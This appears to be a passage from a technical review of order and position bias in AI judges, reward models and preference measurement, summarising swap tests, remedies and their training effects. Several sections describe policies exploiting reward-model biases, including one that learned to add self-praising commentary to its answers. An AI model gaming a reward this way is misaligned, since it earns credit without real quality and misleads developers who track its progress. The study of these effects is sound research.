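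The researchers answer that nearly all the pairs are close paraphrases of equal length, so the better summary is hard to identify and position can decide the judge's choice in any pair. That may be so, but then their interpretation doesn't predict which of these pairs will reverse. Similarity is also a poor measure of the difference in quality. One wrong number can spoil a summary that otherwise matches the other, and two summaries that select different facts can be equally good.

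The results for individual judges support the fallback interpretation slightly more than the pooled averages do. In the three settings with the most reversals, reversed pairs were more alike than consistent ones by 0.017 to 0.020. In the other five settings, the difference was between −0.003 and 0.007. Even the larger gaps are small. When "equal" was available, the pairs that three of the judges called equal in both orders were more alike than the pairs with a winner in both orders by 0.028.

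A stronger test varies how close the options are in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 judges compare every pair in both orders. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, one capable model wrote all six. The share of pairs on which the verdict differed between the two orders was higher in the hard set for all 13 judges, rising from 7.2 to 25.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 16.4 to 50.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the increase may be random variation, which also grows when the answers are close in quality. The study did not subtract the verdict changes that occur when the same comparison is repeated in the same order.

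*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives more direct evidence, from judges that had to answer too early. It compares two ways of getting a verdict. One lets the judge write and then finds the verdict in its text. The other looks only at the first token and takes whichever of the two verdict labels is more probable, even if the model was about to write something else. On 924 pairs, small Qwen3 judges would have started with something other than a verdict in both orders. When the verdict was taken from the first token anyway, swapping the order changed the chosen answer on 89.7 percent of these pairs, compared with 47.5 percent when the judges could write first. In 827 of the 829 first-token reversals, the judge chose whichever answer came first.

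These experiments make the fallback interpretation plausible in general, but that interpretation leaves much of the Guardian data unexplained. All four judges compared the same pairs, with the same differences in quality, yet their reversal rates ranged from 24 to 53 percent. Moving the article changed DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 20 points, even though the summaries stayed the same. Position seems to affect the choice when the summaries are close in quality, but how much it matters and which position benefits depend on the judge and the prompt.

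### An "equal" option and written reflections

A judge that is forced to choose can name a winner even when it has little reason to. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI judges compare 29 pairs of good answers and also score each answer separately. On average, the scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other, but the judges still picked winners. Letting a judge answer "equal" seems like the natural fix.

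Letting the judge answer "equal" did not, on its own, reliably reduce order disagreement. When Zarei and colleagues added this option to the request for one overall verdict, total order disagreement rose in six of the eight settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article above, strict reversals fell from 27.1 to 12.8 percent, but another 26.4 percent of pairs now had a winner in one order and "equal" in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs in that layout, yet its disagreement rose from 53.2 to 69.8 percent, so merely mentioning "equal" in the prompt changed which summary it chose.

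The researchers then combined the option with *reflection*. The judge first writes a short, separate analysis of each summary's factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, without naming a winner. It then uses both analyses to compare the summaries on each criterion. The analyses are the same whichever summary comes first, so order can affect only the final comparison.

To separate the two remedies, the researchers tested criterion-by-criterion judging with each of them, with both and with neither. GPT-4o-mini, with the article below, had these rates of total order disagreement:

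| | No "equal" option | "Equal" option |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 82.2% | 61.1% |
| Reflection | 63.2% | 36.4% |

Together, the remedies cut the disagreement rate from 82.2 to 36.4, a reduction of 56 percent. Across the eight settings, the reduction ranged from 44 to 65 percent, and the combination always had the lowest rate of the four conditions. Each remedy alone increased disagreement in some settings.

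The baseline makes these reductions look larger, because judging by criterion without either remedy often produced more reversals than asking for a single overall verdict. Compared with that simpler forced choice, the combination still had less disagreement in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth, GPT-4o-mini with the article above, disagreement rose from 28.0 to 36.0 percent.

The judges also named far fewer winners. With both remedies and the article below the summaries, the results over all criteria were:

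| Judge | Total order disagreement | Stable abstention | Winner coverage | Reversals among pairs with a winner in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.4% | 54.7% | 8.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.8% | 59.1% | 13.2% | 37.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 12.1% | 64.3% | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0% | 57.8% | 29.2% | 6.9% |

GPT-4o-mini's remaining winners are of little use. When it named a winner in both orders, its choice changed with the order about half the time, as it would if it picked at random. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120b named fewer winners than under forced choice, but when they did name one, they usually picked the same summary after the order was swapped.

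The abstentions matter more for some criteria than for others. On fluency, the judges answered "equal" in both orders for 59 to 98 percent of pairs. Current models nearly always write fluent prose, so "equal" may often be the correct answer. Judging informativeness requires deciding which facts matter, and median disagreement there was 42.7 percent even with both remedies, compared with 4.0 percent for fluency. GPT-OSS-120b still found a consistent winner on informativeness for about two thirds of the pairs. An editor who mainly cares about coverage of the facts would do better to look at informativeness alone than at an average across criteria, since fluency adds mostly ties. Averaging the verdicts over both orders is another option, but it has its own drawbacks.

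### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

Suppose that one summary in each pair really is better and the judge must name a winner. On a reversed pair it is right in exactly one of the two orders. If r is the share of reversed pairs and a is the judge's accuracy on the others, then

accuracy over both orders = (1 − r) × a + r / 2.

DeepSeek-V3.1's reversal rate with the article above is r = 0.53, so its accuracy cannot exceed 0.47 + 0.265 = 73.5 percent. Many reversals therefore prove that a judge is unreliable, but a judge with no reversals can still have any accuracy from 0 to 100 percent, because accuracy equals a when r = 0. For example, a judge that always prefers the summary with more factual errors passes the swap test.

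*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open-weight judges on 534 pairs with a known better answer. In the original order, the judges chose that answer on 60 to 69 percent of the pairs where swapping the order left their verdict unchanged, and on 47 to 51 percent of the pairs where it reversed their verdict. Consistent verdicts were more likely to be correct, but they were still wrong in 31 to 40 percent of cases.

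More consistent models tend to be more accurate. Among the 13 judges that Feng and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between inconsistency and error rate was 0.89. But stronger models may simply be better at both, so making one judge more consistent, for example by letting it answer "equal", may not make it more accurate. Zarei and colleagues collected no human judgments, so the effect of their remedies on accuracy is unknown.

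Agreement among several judges does not prove that they are accurate either. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports an analysis by the Arena team, which collects people's votes between pairs of model answers. Twelve models judged 1,460 of these pairs. When all twelve chose the same answer, their choice matched the person's vote only 60.6 percent of the time. Votes reflect taste as well as quality, so some of the remaining 39.4 percent may not be errors by the judges.

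### Results for other judges

Studies of position bias often report a net preference, meaning how far the share of verdicts for the first position is from one half. Under forced choice this follows from the two kinds of reversal. If F is the share of pairs where the first position wins twice, and S the share where the second wins twice, then

share of verdicts for the first position = 1/2 + (F − S) / 2.

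For GPT-OSS-120b with the article below, this is 0.5 + (0.113 − 0.123) / 2 = 49.5 percent. The net preference is only half a percentage point, although the verdict reversed in 23.7 percent of the pairs. As with the letter counts in multiple-choice tests, the net preference can be small even when many verdicts change with the order.

Norman and colleagues measured both quantities on models released up to April 2026. On MT-Bench, the net preferences of 21 judges ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen3 8B. Among the 16 judges with data on individual reversals, the median reversal rate was 9 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Qwen3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges, so asking it the same question again would not have exposed its bias. The researchers switched off reasoning in models such as GPT-5.4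 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models may do better in normal use.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, found that order had a small effect on GPT-5.2's rankings. The model ranked five answers at a time, presented in random order, 15,000 times. If order had no effect, the answer in each position would be ranked first about 20 percent of the time. The observed shares ranged from 17.9 to 22.4 percent. Opposite changes can cancel out in these shares, so they do not measure how many individual rankings would change under another order.

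A judge's preference for one position can differ greatly between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net preference of only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test on chat answers. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 794 pairs on which Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and one pair on which it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more even, with 68 pairs for second place and 38 for first. An editor who plans to use an AI judge on summaries should therefore run the swap test on summaries, however the judge did on chat answers.

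The order of the answers affects the newest judges less. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five 2026 models (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol) on 439 pairs of answers to questions ranging from code to role play. Swapping the answers hardly changed the verdicts, after accounting for changes that also occurred when the same prompt was repeated exactly. However, the source data marked one answer in each pair as better, so many of the comparisons may have been easier than a choice between two summaries of equal length. When one option is clearly better, order may not change the result. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges compared a stronger Gemini model with a weaker one, and the same model won all ten runs in both orders.

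Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly changed its verdicts when it wrote a short explanation first. The difference may come from their additional training or from the lack of a written explanation. Villuri and colleagues found that the small Qwen3 judges they tested also reversed their verdicts far more often when they could not write before deciding, which supports the second possibility.

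## Reward models that read answers in order

When an AI judge picks the wrong summary, the editor miscounts a win. A *reward model* is a judge whose scores or verdicts train another model, so its mistakes can change how that model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the *policy*) writes answers, the reward model evaluates them, and an algorithm makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. If the reward model favors answers that appear in a certain position, the policy can earn reward unrelated to the quality of its answers.

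### Scoring answers separately or together

A *scalar reward model* reads a request and one answer and returns a number, r. To compare answers a and b to a request x, developers run the model twice and put the two numbers into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a beats b | x) = exp r(x, a) / (exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b)) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)).

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1, a wins with probability σ(2 − 1) = 73 percent. Swapping the answers gives b a probability of σ(1 − 2) = 27 percent, so a still has 73 percent. The model reads each answer separately, so their order cannot affect the result.

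Developers train the model with the same formula. They collect pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, then adjust r to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse)). *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) gives this standard loss in its account of reward models for images.

A *pairwise generative reward model* reads two answers in one prompt, writes a comparison, and then names a winner or scores each answer. One answer has to come first, so the model can have a position bias.

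Developers may accept that risk because a scalar model can be easier for the policy to exploit. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a language model on creative writing with each kind of reward. On their own test of writing preferences, the scalar reward model was more accurate, at 64.7 percent against 57.5. Yet the policy it trained produced some unreadable text and about seven times as much commentary explaining or praising its own answers. A separate scoring model, which agreed well with human ratings, gave this policy 2.83 and the one trained on pairwise verdicts 3.84. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the reward model may not explain the whole gap. The gap was smaller when training started from a model that could already write well, with people preferring the pairwise-trained policy in 28 cases and the scalar-trained one in 18, with 120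 ties.

Comparing answers directly does not always give better verdicts than scoring them separately. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 250 pairs of a correct and an incorrect mathematical proof. When Claude Opus 4.5 scored the proofs separately, it gave the correct one the higher score in 70.1 percent of pairs. When it compared them directly, it picked the correct proof in both orders in 59.8 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 50.9 and 25.2 percent. The second test is stricter, since a coin toss for each verdict would pass it only 25 percent of the time, but Gemini did no better than that. Some models did slightly better with direct comparison, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which rose from 36.4 percent with separate scores to 37.6 percent.

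### When the list is inside the request

The Bradley-Terry formula guarantees only that the order of the two answers has no effect. A request can also contain a list, such as "Should I take the train, the coach or the flight?", and a scalar model reads that list in order, so the order can still affect the score.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five scalar reward models. Three came from the Skywork series, including the one that led the RewardBench2 ranking at the time. The others were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one built on DeBERTa. The researchers put a question and its four options into the request, scored a reply for each option, and counted the highest-scoring option as the model's choice. They then moved the correct option through all four positions and recorded the accuracy at each.

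They ran the test in two formats. The first listed the options under the letters A to D. The second put them in a sentence without letters ("The answer is either …"), and the reply was only the chosen answer. Because the wording of that reply stayed the same when the options were reordered, any change in its score could come only from their order in the request.

All five models showed position effects. Fein and colleagues reported deviations of 2 to 28 percent across positions, though the smallest individual figure was 0.8 points. DeBERTa favored the last option, while the other four models favored the first over the last. The biases were largest on school mathematics.

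The researchers then tried to remove the bias without retraining the models. A reward model turns a text into a long vector of numbers, h, and computes the score from that vector. For each position, they averaged the vectors of replies that chose an option there, subtracted the average for replies that chose an option elsewhere, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a *probe direction*, p, which should represent the position of the chosen option. *Nulling* the probe removes the part of h that lies along p before the model computes its score:

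h_nulled = h − (p · h) p.

For four positions, they made the directions perpendicular and removed them all. The table gives the results before and after removal, in percentage points. The two columns with letters show the standard deviation of accuracy across positions, and the last column shows the gap between first and last place.

| Reward model | Letters, school math | Letters, MMLU | No letters, school math |
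|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 → 4.3 | 15.0 → 7.7 | 37.2 → 8.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 → 16.0 | 1.4 → 1.5 | 4.4 → 2.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 → 6.4 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 7.5 → 2.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 → 7.9 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 18.2 → 16.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 → 7.7 | 0.8 → 0.9 | 24.3 → 19.1 |

Nulling removed most of DeBERTa's bias on school math but much less of the bias in the newer models. Skywork-Llama-8B, the top-ranked model, still had a gap of 19 points. Nulling lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The newer models may represent position in a more complicated way than a few directions can capture, which would explain the uneven results.

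Fein and colleagues argue that a policy could learn such a bias from its reward model and, for example, recommend whichever option the user mentions first. They did not train a policy to test this.

### Reversing the two answers

The obvious test for a pairwise model is to reverse the answers. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five small models on six sets of pairs, first in a fixed order, then with every pair reversed, then with each pair shuffled at random. The table shows accuracy in percent on PPE-IFEval, a test of instruction following. The last column gives the gap between a model's best and worst scores across the three orderings, averaged over all six sets.

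| Reward model | One order | Reverse order | Shuffled | Average gap, six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 75.8 | 29.6 | 51.0 | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen) | 50.4 | 54.8 | 55.2 | 4.6 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 54.7 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 6.2 |
| Rubric-RM | 67.2 | 70.8 | 67.0 | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.0 | 71.8 | 70.8 | 1.3 |

RRM-7B's score fell from the highest in the table to the lowest when the answers were swapped. Its two scores differ by 46.2 percentage points, so at least 46.2 percent of its verdicts must have changed from right to wrong. Someone who tested only the first order would have thought RRM-7B was the best of the five models, when it does little better than guessing.

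Rubric-ARM is Xu and colleagues' own model. It first uses the request alone to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, and then checks both answers against it. The order of the answers therefore can't affect the criteria. Rubric-RM, an earlier model with the same two steps but simpler training, was nearly as stable, so the rubric may account for much of the improvement.

A rubric does not always help this much. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, judges of generated images had accuracy gaps of 30.2 to 34.6 points between the two orders. When the judges used rubrics they had written without examples, the gaps were still 27.8 to 31.6 points. With rubrics based on examples of human preferences, the gaps fell to between 8.9 and 10.3 points. Video reward models have the problem too. *AesRM* (2026) reports that an earlier pairwise model, UniRM, reversed its preference on 29.9 percent of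 pairs in one video test and 10.4 percent in another.

### What the bias does to training

Suppose a pairwise model compares each answer from the policy with a reference answer. Let Δ be the policy's lead in quality, on the same scale as r, and let b be the advantage of standing first. The policy's answer wins with probability

- σ(Δ + b) if it stands first
- σ(Δ − b) if it stands second
- ½ σ(Δ + b) + ½ σ(Δ − b) if a coin toss decides the order.

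A bias of b = 1 is realistic for a weak reward model. With Δ = 0.14, it gives accuracies of 75.8 and 29.7 percent in the two orders, almost exactly RRM-7B's results. This assumes that the better answer was always in the same position and that all pairs were equally hard. The table shows how often the policy wins with this bias and with a much stronger one.

| | No bias | b = 1, always first | b = 1, random order | b = 3, always first | b = 3, random order |
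|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the reference (Δ = 0) | 50.0% | 73.1% | 50.0% | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| Better than the reference (Δ = 1) | 73.1% | 88.1% | 69.0% | 98.2% | 55.1% |
| Extra wins for the better answer | 23.1 | 15.0 | 19.0 | 2.9 | 5.1 |

If the policy's answer always comes first, it wins 73.1 percent of comparisons with an equally good reference when b = 1. The 23.1 points above 50 percent come only from the answer's position, but a developer who tracks the win rate could mistake them for progress.

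Whether a reward model's order bias misleads training depends on the training method. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several answers to the same request and subtracts their average reward from each, so a bonus cancels out if all the answers receive it, but not if only some do. For example, if a training set always lists answers from one source first and answers from another second, the bias makes the first source win too often, and the policy learns to imitate that source.

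With a random order, equally good answers each win half the time, as they should. But the order still determines many of the verdicts, so a better answer wins less often than it would without the bias. Distinguishing a better answer from an equally good one with the same confidence takes about one and a half times as many comparisons when b = 1 as it does with no bias, and more than 20 times as many when b = 3.

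Reinforcement learning is likely to bring out position bias, because it often compares answers that the same policy wrote at the same stage of training. In Feng and colleagues' tests of AI judges, verdicts depended more on order when one model had written all the answers. A reward model that passes a swap test before training may also fail later, because, as Pan and colleagues point out, the policy's answers move further from those the reward model was trained on as the policy changes.

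### Training a reward model to ignore order

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the answers while training the reward model. Xu and colleagues start from pairs in which the better answer is known. They put each pair in random order, have the model write its verdict, and give a reward of 1 if the verdict is right. A model that always picks the first answer is then right half the time, which is no better than guessing. They credit this step for Rubric-ARM's stability, but they did not train a version without shuffling, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from this step.

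Training on balanced examples may not be enough to prevent position bias. Jia and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 1,000 pairs in both orders and found that it favored the first answer about 60 percent of the time. They kept only the 500 pairs it had judged correctly in both orders and trained their own model on those judgments. Although these examples favored neither position, the new model leaned toward the second answer.

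After reinforcement learning on both orders, the model chose the first answer close to 50 percent of the time on average, but the share still varied between batches. Jia and colleagues reduced this variation by giving less weight to correct verdicts for whichever position was winning too often. If the first answer wins 60 of 100 comparisons in a batch, a correct verdict for first place counts 40/50 = 0.8 times as much as usual, and one for second place counts 60/50 = 1.2 times as much. The researchers did not report how many individual verdicts still depended on order, which can't be determined from an even split.

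*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and rewards the model for giving the correct verdict in both orders. The table compares this rule with two alternatives, showing the average reward four imaginary judges would earn under each.

| Judge | Reward for being right in one random order | Reward for being right in both orders | Reward for the same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
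| Always picks the first answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always picks the longer answer, which is better in 60% of pairs | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Always picks the better answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When a judge sees each pair of answers in one random order, always picking the first answer gets as much reward on average as tossing a coin. If the reward requires the correct verdict in both orders, a judge that always picks the first answer gets no reward. Rewarding a judge only for giving the same verdict in both orders also removes position bias, but a judge that always picks the longer answer then gets as much reward as a perfect one. The reward therefore has to include correctness, which requires developers to know which answer is better.

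Using only labels that mark the better answer in each pair, Whitehouse and colleagues also trained models that score each answer without seeing the other. These models write out their reasoning, as pairwise models do, and the researchers found them effective against position bias.

### Training on a model's own agreement

Labels from people are expensive, so some developers let the reward model produce its own. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, do this in four steps:

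1. The model judges the same pair eight times. Each verdict counts as −1 for answer 1 or +1 for answer 2, and the method averages them.
2. It adds the average of the labels that the pair received in earlier rounds of training.
3. The sign of the sum becomes the new label. If the sum is zero, the pair earns no reward in that round.
4. Each verdict that matches the label earns 1, and each verdict that contradicts it earns −1. Verdicts that match can earn another 0.1 if their written reasoning closely resembles the reasoning in the other attempts.

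Suppose five of the eight verdicts favor answer 2, for an average of +0.25, and the earlier labels were −1, −1 and +1, for an average of −0.33. The sum is −0.08, so the label is answer 1, and the five verdicts for answer 2 lose a point each even though they were the majority. Including the earlier labels keeps one unusual round from changing the direction of training.

None of these steps swaps the order of the answers. If a pair keeps its order throughout training, a model that always picks the first answer makes the same choice every time and gets the full reward. The method therefore depends on starting with a model that is usually right. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, 80 percent of the labels matched the human labels at the start, and 91.5 percent matched after 320 training steps.

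Order consistency still improved. On JudgeBench, Qwen3-4B was right in both orders on 50.0 percent of pairs before training and 56.1 percent afterward. Ordinary training with human labels raised the figure only to 51.1 percent. Without the bonus for similar reasoning, the method reached only 52.0 percent, but for the larger Qwen3-8B the bonus added less than a percentage point.

### Consistent without being more accurate

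A score that counts only pairs judged correctly in both orders can rise even if the model gets no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Suppose a model's verdicts on ten pairs used to reverse when the answers were swapped. After training, it judges five of those pairs correctly in both orders and the other five incorrectly in both. The score rises by five pairs, but average accuracy over the two orders stays the same, because the model already judged each of the ten pairs correctly in one order.

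Liang and colleagues' results on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, allow an estimate of how much of this happened. They report both ordinary accuracy and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders. If ordinary accuracy is close to the average over the two orders, then

reversed = 2 × (accuracy − right in both orders),

and the remaining pairs are wrong in both orders. For Qwen3-4B, this gives:

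| Version | Accuracy | Right in both orders | Reversed (estimate) | Wrong in both orders (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.6% | 69.7% | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Trained on human labels | 80.0% | 71.4% | 17.2% | 11.4% |
| ConsistRM | 80.3% | 74.2% | 12.2% | 13.6% |

ConsistRM removed about a third of the reversals. The model now judges most of those pairs correctly in both orders, so its accuracy rose by 1.7 points. But the share of pairs it gets wrong in both orders also seems to have risen by about a point, whereas training on human labels lowered it. A point is only about 30 of the test's 2,985 pairs, so the rise could be chance.

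A pair that the reward model misjudges in both orders is worse for the policy than a pair whose verdict reverses when the order changes. If the order is random, a pair with a reversing verdict rewards the better answer half the time and the worse answer half the time, so the two cancel over many comparisons. A consistent error rewards the worse answer every time. It also passes the filter that Xu and colleagues use in one of their training methods, which keeps a pair only if the reward model gives the same verdict in both orders.

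## Asking a model which of two outcomes it prefers

If swapping the order of a correct and an incorrect proof changes which one a reward model prefers, the model is wrong in one of the two orders. But when a model is asked for its own preference, such as between a car and 3,000 dollars, it can pick either without making a mistake. If its pick depends on the order, the reason may be that it values both equally. Researchers who study what models value therefore have to work out what an order effect means, as well as how to remove it.

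### From forced choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues measured the preferences of 23 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each prompt listed two outcomes as options A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. In most experiments they sent each prompt ten times, then swapped the outcomes and sent it ten more times. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to pick the most informative pairs to compare.

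The researchers then fitted a *random utility model*, which gives each outcome an average value, μ, and a variance, v, for how much that value fluctuates from one answer to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(v(x) + v(y))).

The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50 percent and 1 into 84 percent. If a car has an average value of 1 and 10,000 dollars an average value of 2, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the money 84 percent of the time. The researchers find the values and variances that best reproduce the observed choices, then test whether these also predict choices between pairs left out of the fit.

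The predictions were better for larger models. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow. They asked hypothetical questions, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a similar trend in 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose.

Some pairs still showed strong order effects. On pairs without a clear favorite, GPT-4o often answered "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually answered "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for.

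### What "always A" could mean

Suppose a model chooses between a car and 3,000 dollars ten times in each order. The table shows four invented patterns. Option A is always listed first, so label bias and position bias look the same.

| Pattern | Car chosen when listed first | Car chosen when listed second | Average for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm preference for the car | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
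| Always the first option | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Pure noise | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Mild preference for the car plus position bias | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 70% |

"Always the first option" and "pure noise" both average to 50 percent, so a utility model that uses only the averages treats both as a tie, even though the first pattern is completely predictable. It also cannot distinguish the last pattern from that of a model with no position bias that chooses the car seven times out of ten in each order.

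Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as indifference. They think a model forced to choose between outcomes it values equally defaults to one letter, so averaging over both orders correctly gives a 50–50 preference. As evidence, they report that across many models, utilities fitted to averaged choices predicted held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging. They also report that GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between a car and 3,000 dollars, but chose the car over 1,000 dollars, and 10,000 dollars over the car, whichever option came first.

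The better predictions show that some of a model's preferences can be meaningful even when order affects its answers on some pairs. The predictions are weaker evidence that the model is indifferent between the outcomes in those pairs. Without averaging, a model that always answers "A" appears to strongly prefer whichever outcome was listed first, and these apparent preferences do not fit any consistent ranking. Averaging removes them whether the model is indifferent, pays no attention to the two outcomes, or has a weak preference that its habit of answering "A" overrides.

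The car example does show that GPT-4o pays attention to the amounts, but a weak preference would explain it as well as indifference. Imagine a model that values the car at 4,000 dollars and treats whatever is listed as A as if it were worth 2,000 dollars more:

| Choice | Money listed as A | Car listed as A |
|---|---|---|
| Car or 1,000 dollars | 3,000 against 4,000: car | 6,000 against 1,000: car |
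| Car or 3,000 dollars | 5,000 against 4,000: money | 6,000 against 3,000: car |
| Car or 10,000 dollars | 12,000 against 4,000: money | 6,000 against 10,000: money |

This model gives the same six answers as GPT-4o, but it prefers the car to 3,000 dollars by a margin of 1,000, and averaging would record that preference as a tie.

There is some evidence for a bonus of this kind, one that is always present but changes only close choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. For the open-weight models, they could read the score behind each answer letter directly. They found that moving an investment to another place in the menu can change the value a model attaches to it, but this affects the choice only when the model is nearly indifferent. A placeholder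 that a model uses only for ties would not affect the scores of clear choices.

If the bonus is roughly constant, researchers can estimate it instead of averaging it away. *DIAL* (2026) does this for AI judges by adding a bonus for the first position, like the b in the reward-model example, to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimating it along with the options' scores. If the model always picks the first option in a pair, its answers on that pair give little evidence about which option scores higher, but comparisons with other options can provide that evidence. The method assumes that b is the same for every pair, which may not be true for a model's preferences over very different outcomes.

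### Telling indifference from other causes

Two outcomes can also be *incomparable*, meaning that the model neither prefers one nor values them equally. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), a paper on university admissions, describes indifference as information that two options are equally good and incomparability as a lack of information. For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in music against one in law, yet not think the two are equally good.

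Slightly improving one option can distinguish these cases. If a model values the car and 3,000 dollars equally, it should prefer 3,100 dollars to the car in both orders. If it cannot compare them, the extra 100 dollars may not give it a preference. If it ignores what the options are, even 10,000 dollars will not change its choice. The table shows what each explanation of "always A" predicts.

| Explanation | Money rises to 3,100 dollars | Money rises to 10,000 dollars | "Equal" and "cannot say" allowed |
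|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Money in both orders | Money in both orders | "Equal" at 3,000, money at 3,100 |
| Incomparability | Possibly still "A" | Probably money in both orders | "Cannot say" at 3,000 and perhaps at 3,100 |
| Inattention | Still "A" | Still "A" | Reply unrelated to the amounts |
| Weak preference for the car, larger bonus for A | Probably still "A" | Money in both orders | Possibly still "A" |

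Mazeika and colleagues used 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 dollars, which are too far apart for this test. These amounts rule out inattention but not incomparability or a weak preference. The extra amount should be small, but the model may not register a small difference, so researchers would also have to check that it prefers 3,100 dollars to 3,000 in both orders. To tell a weak preference from incomparability, they could change the letters or have the model write out its choice. Either change might shrink the bonus enough for the preference to show.

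Choices that depend on how the options are presented may be a sign of incomplete preferences. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) considers the reply that people have complete preferences but express them with random errors. It objects that people's choices change systematically with how the options are presented, which random errors would not explain. A model that always answers "A", whichever outcome has that label, also shows a systematic effect of presentation.

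Another approach is to tell the model that someone is indifferent and see what it chooses for them. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models act as users with certain traits. One question offered two phone cases that differed only in color, vivid tangerine and muted pewter. The prompt said that the user had no consistent preference about how vivid colors should be, and the researchers varied only the user's attitude to risk. They required only that this attitude not affect the choice, and not that the choices split evenly, because a user with no preference may always take the pewter case.

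In 38 to 76 percent of 477 test cases, depending on the model, the probability of choosing a color changed by more than 15 percentage points. When the prompt stated a color preference instead, a change this large occurred in at most 3.6 percent of cases. In 515 of 800 evaluations on another set of questions, the models correctly reported the user's neutrality at least 90 percent of the time, yet their choices still shifted by more than the threshold.

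A forced choice can therefore suggest a preference the model doesn't have, because a loose association, such as the one between taking risks and bright colors, decides the answer. Ren and colleagues measured the shifts separately for each order and labeling before averaging them, so swapping the cases would not remove the problem. However, the models were choosing for an imaginary user and may behave differently when asked for their own preferences.

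### Adding a neutral answer

In the most disputed result of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries, comparing every pair in both directions. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model again favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair.

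The study concludes that the question format produced the ranking, not a stable bias in the model. That is plausible, but GPT-4o may also have learned that "no preference" is the proper reply to a question about the value of lives. A ranking could then still affect its decisions when it has to choose, for example when it allocates scarce medicine. Answers on the five-point scale, which lets the model decline to rank the countries, may not predict those decisions.

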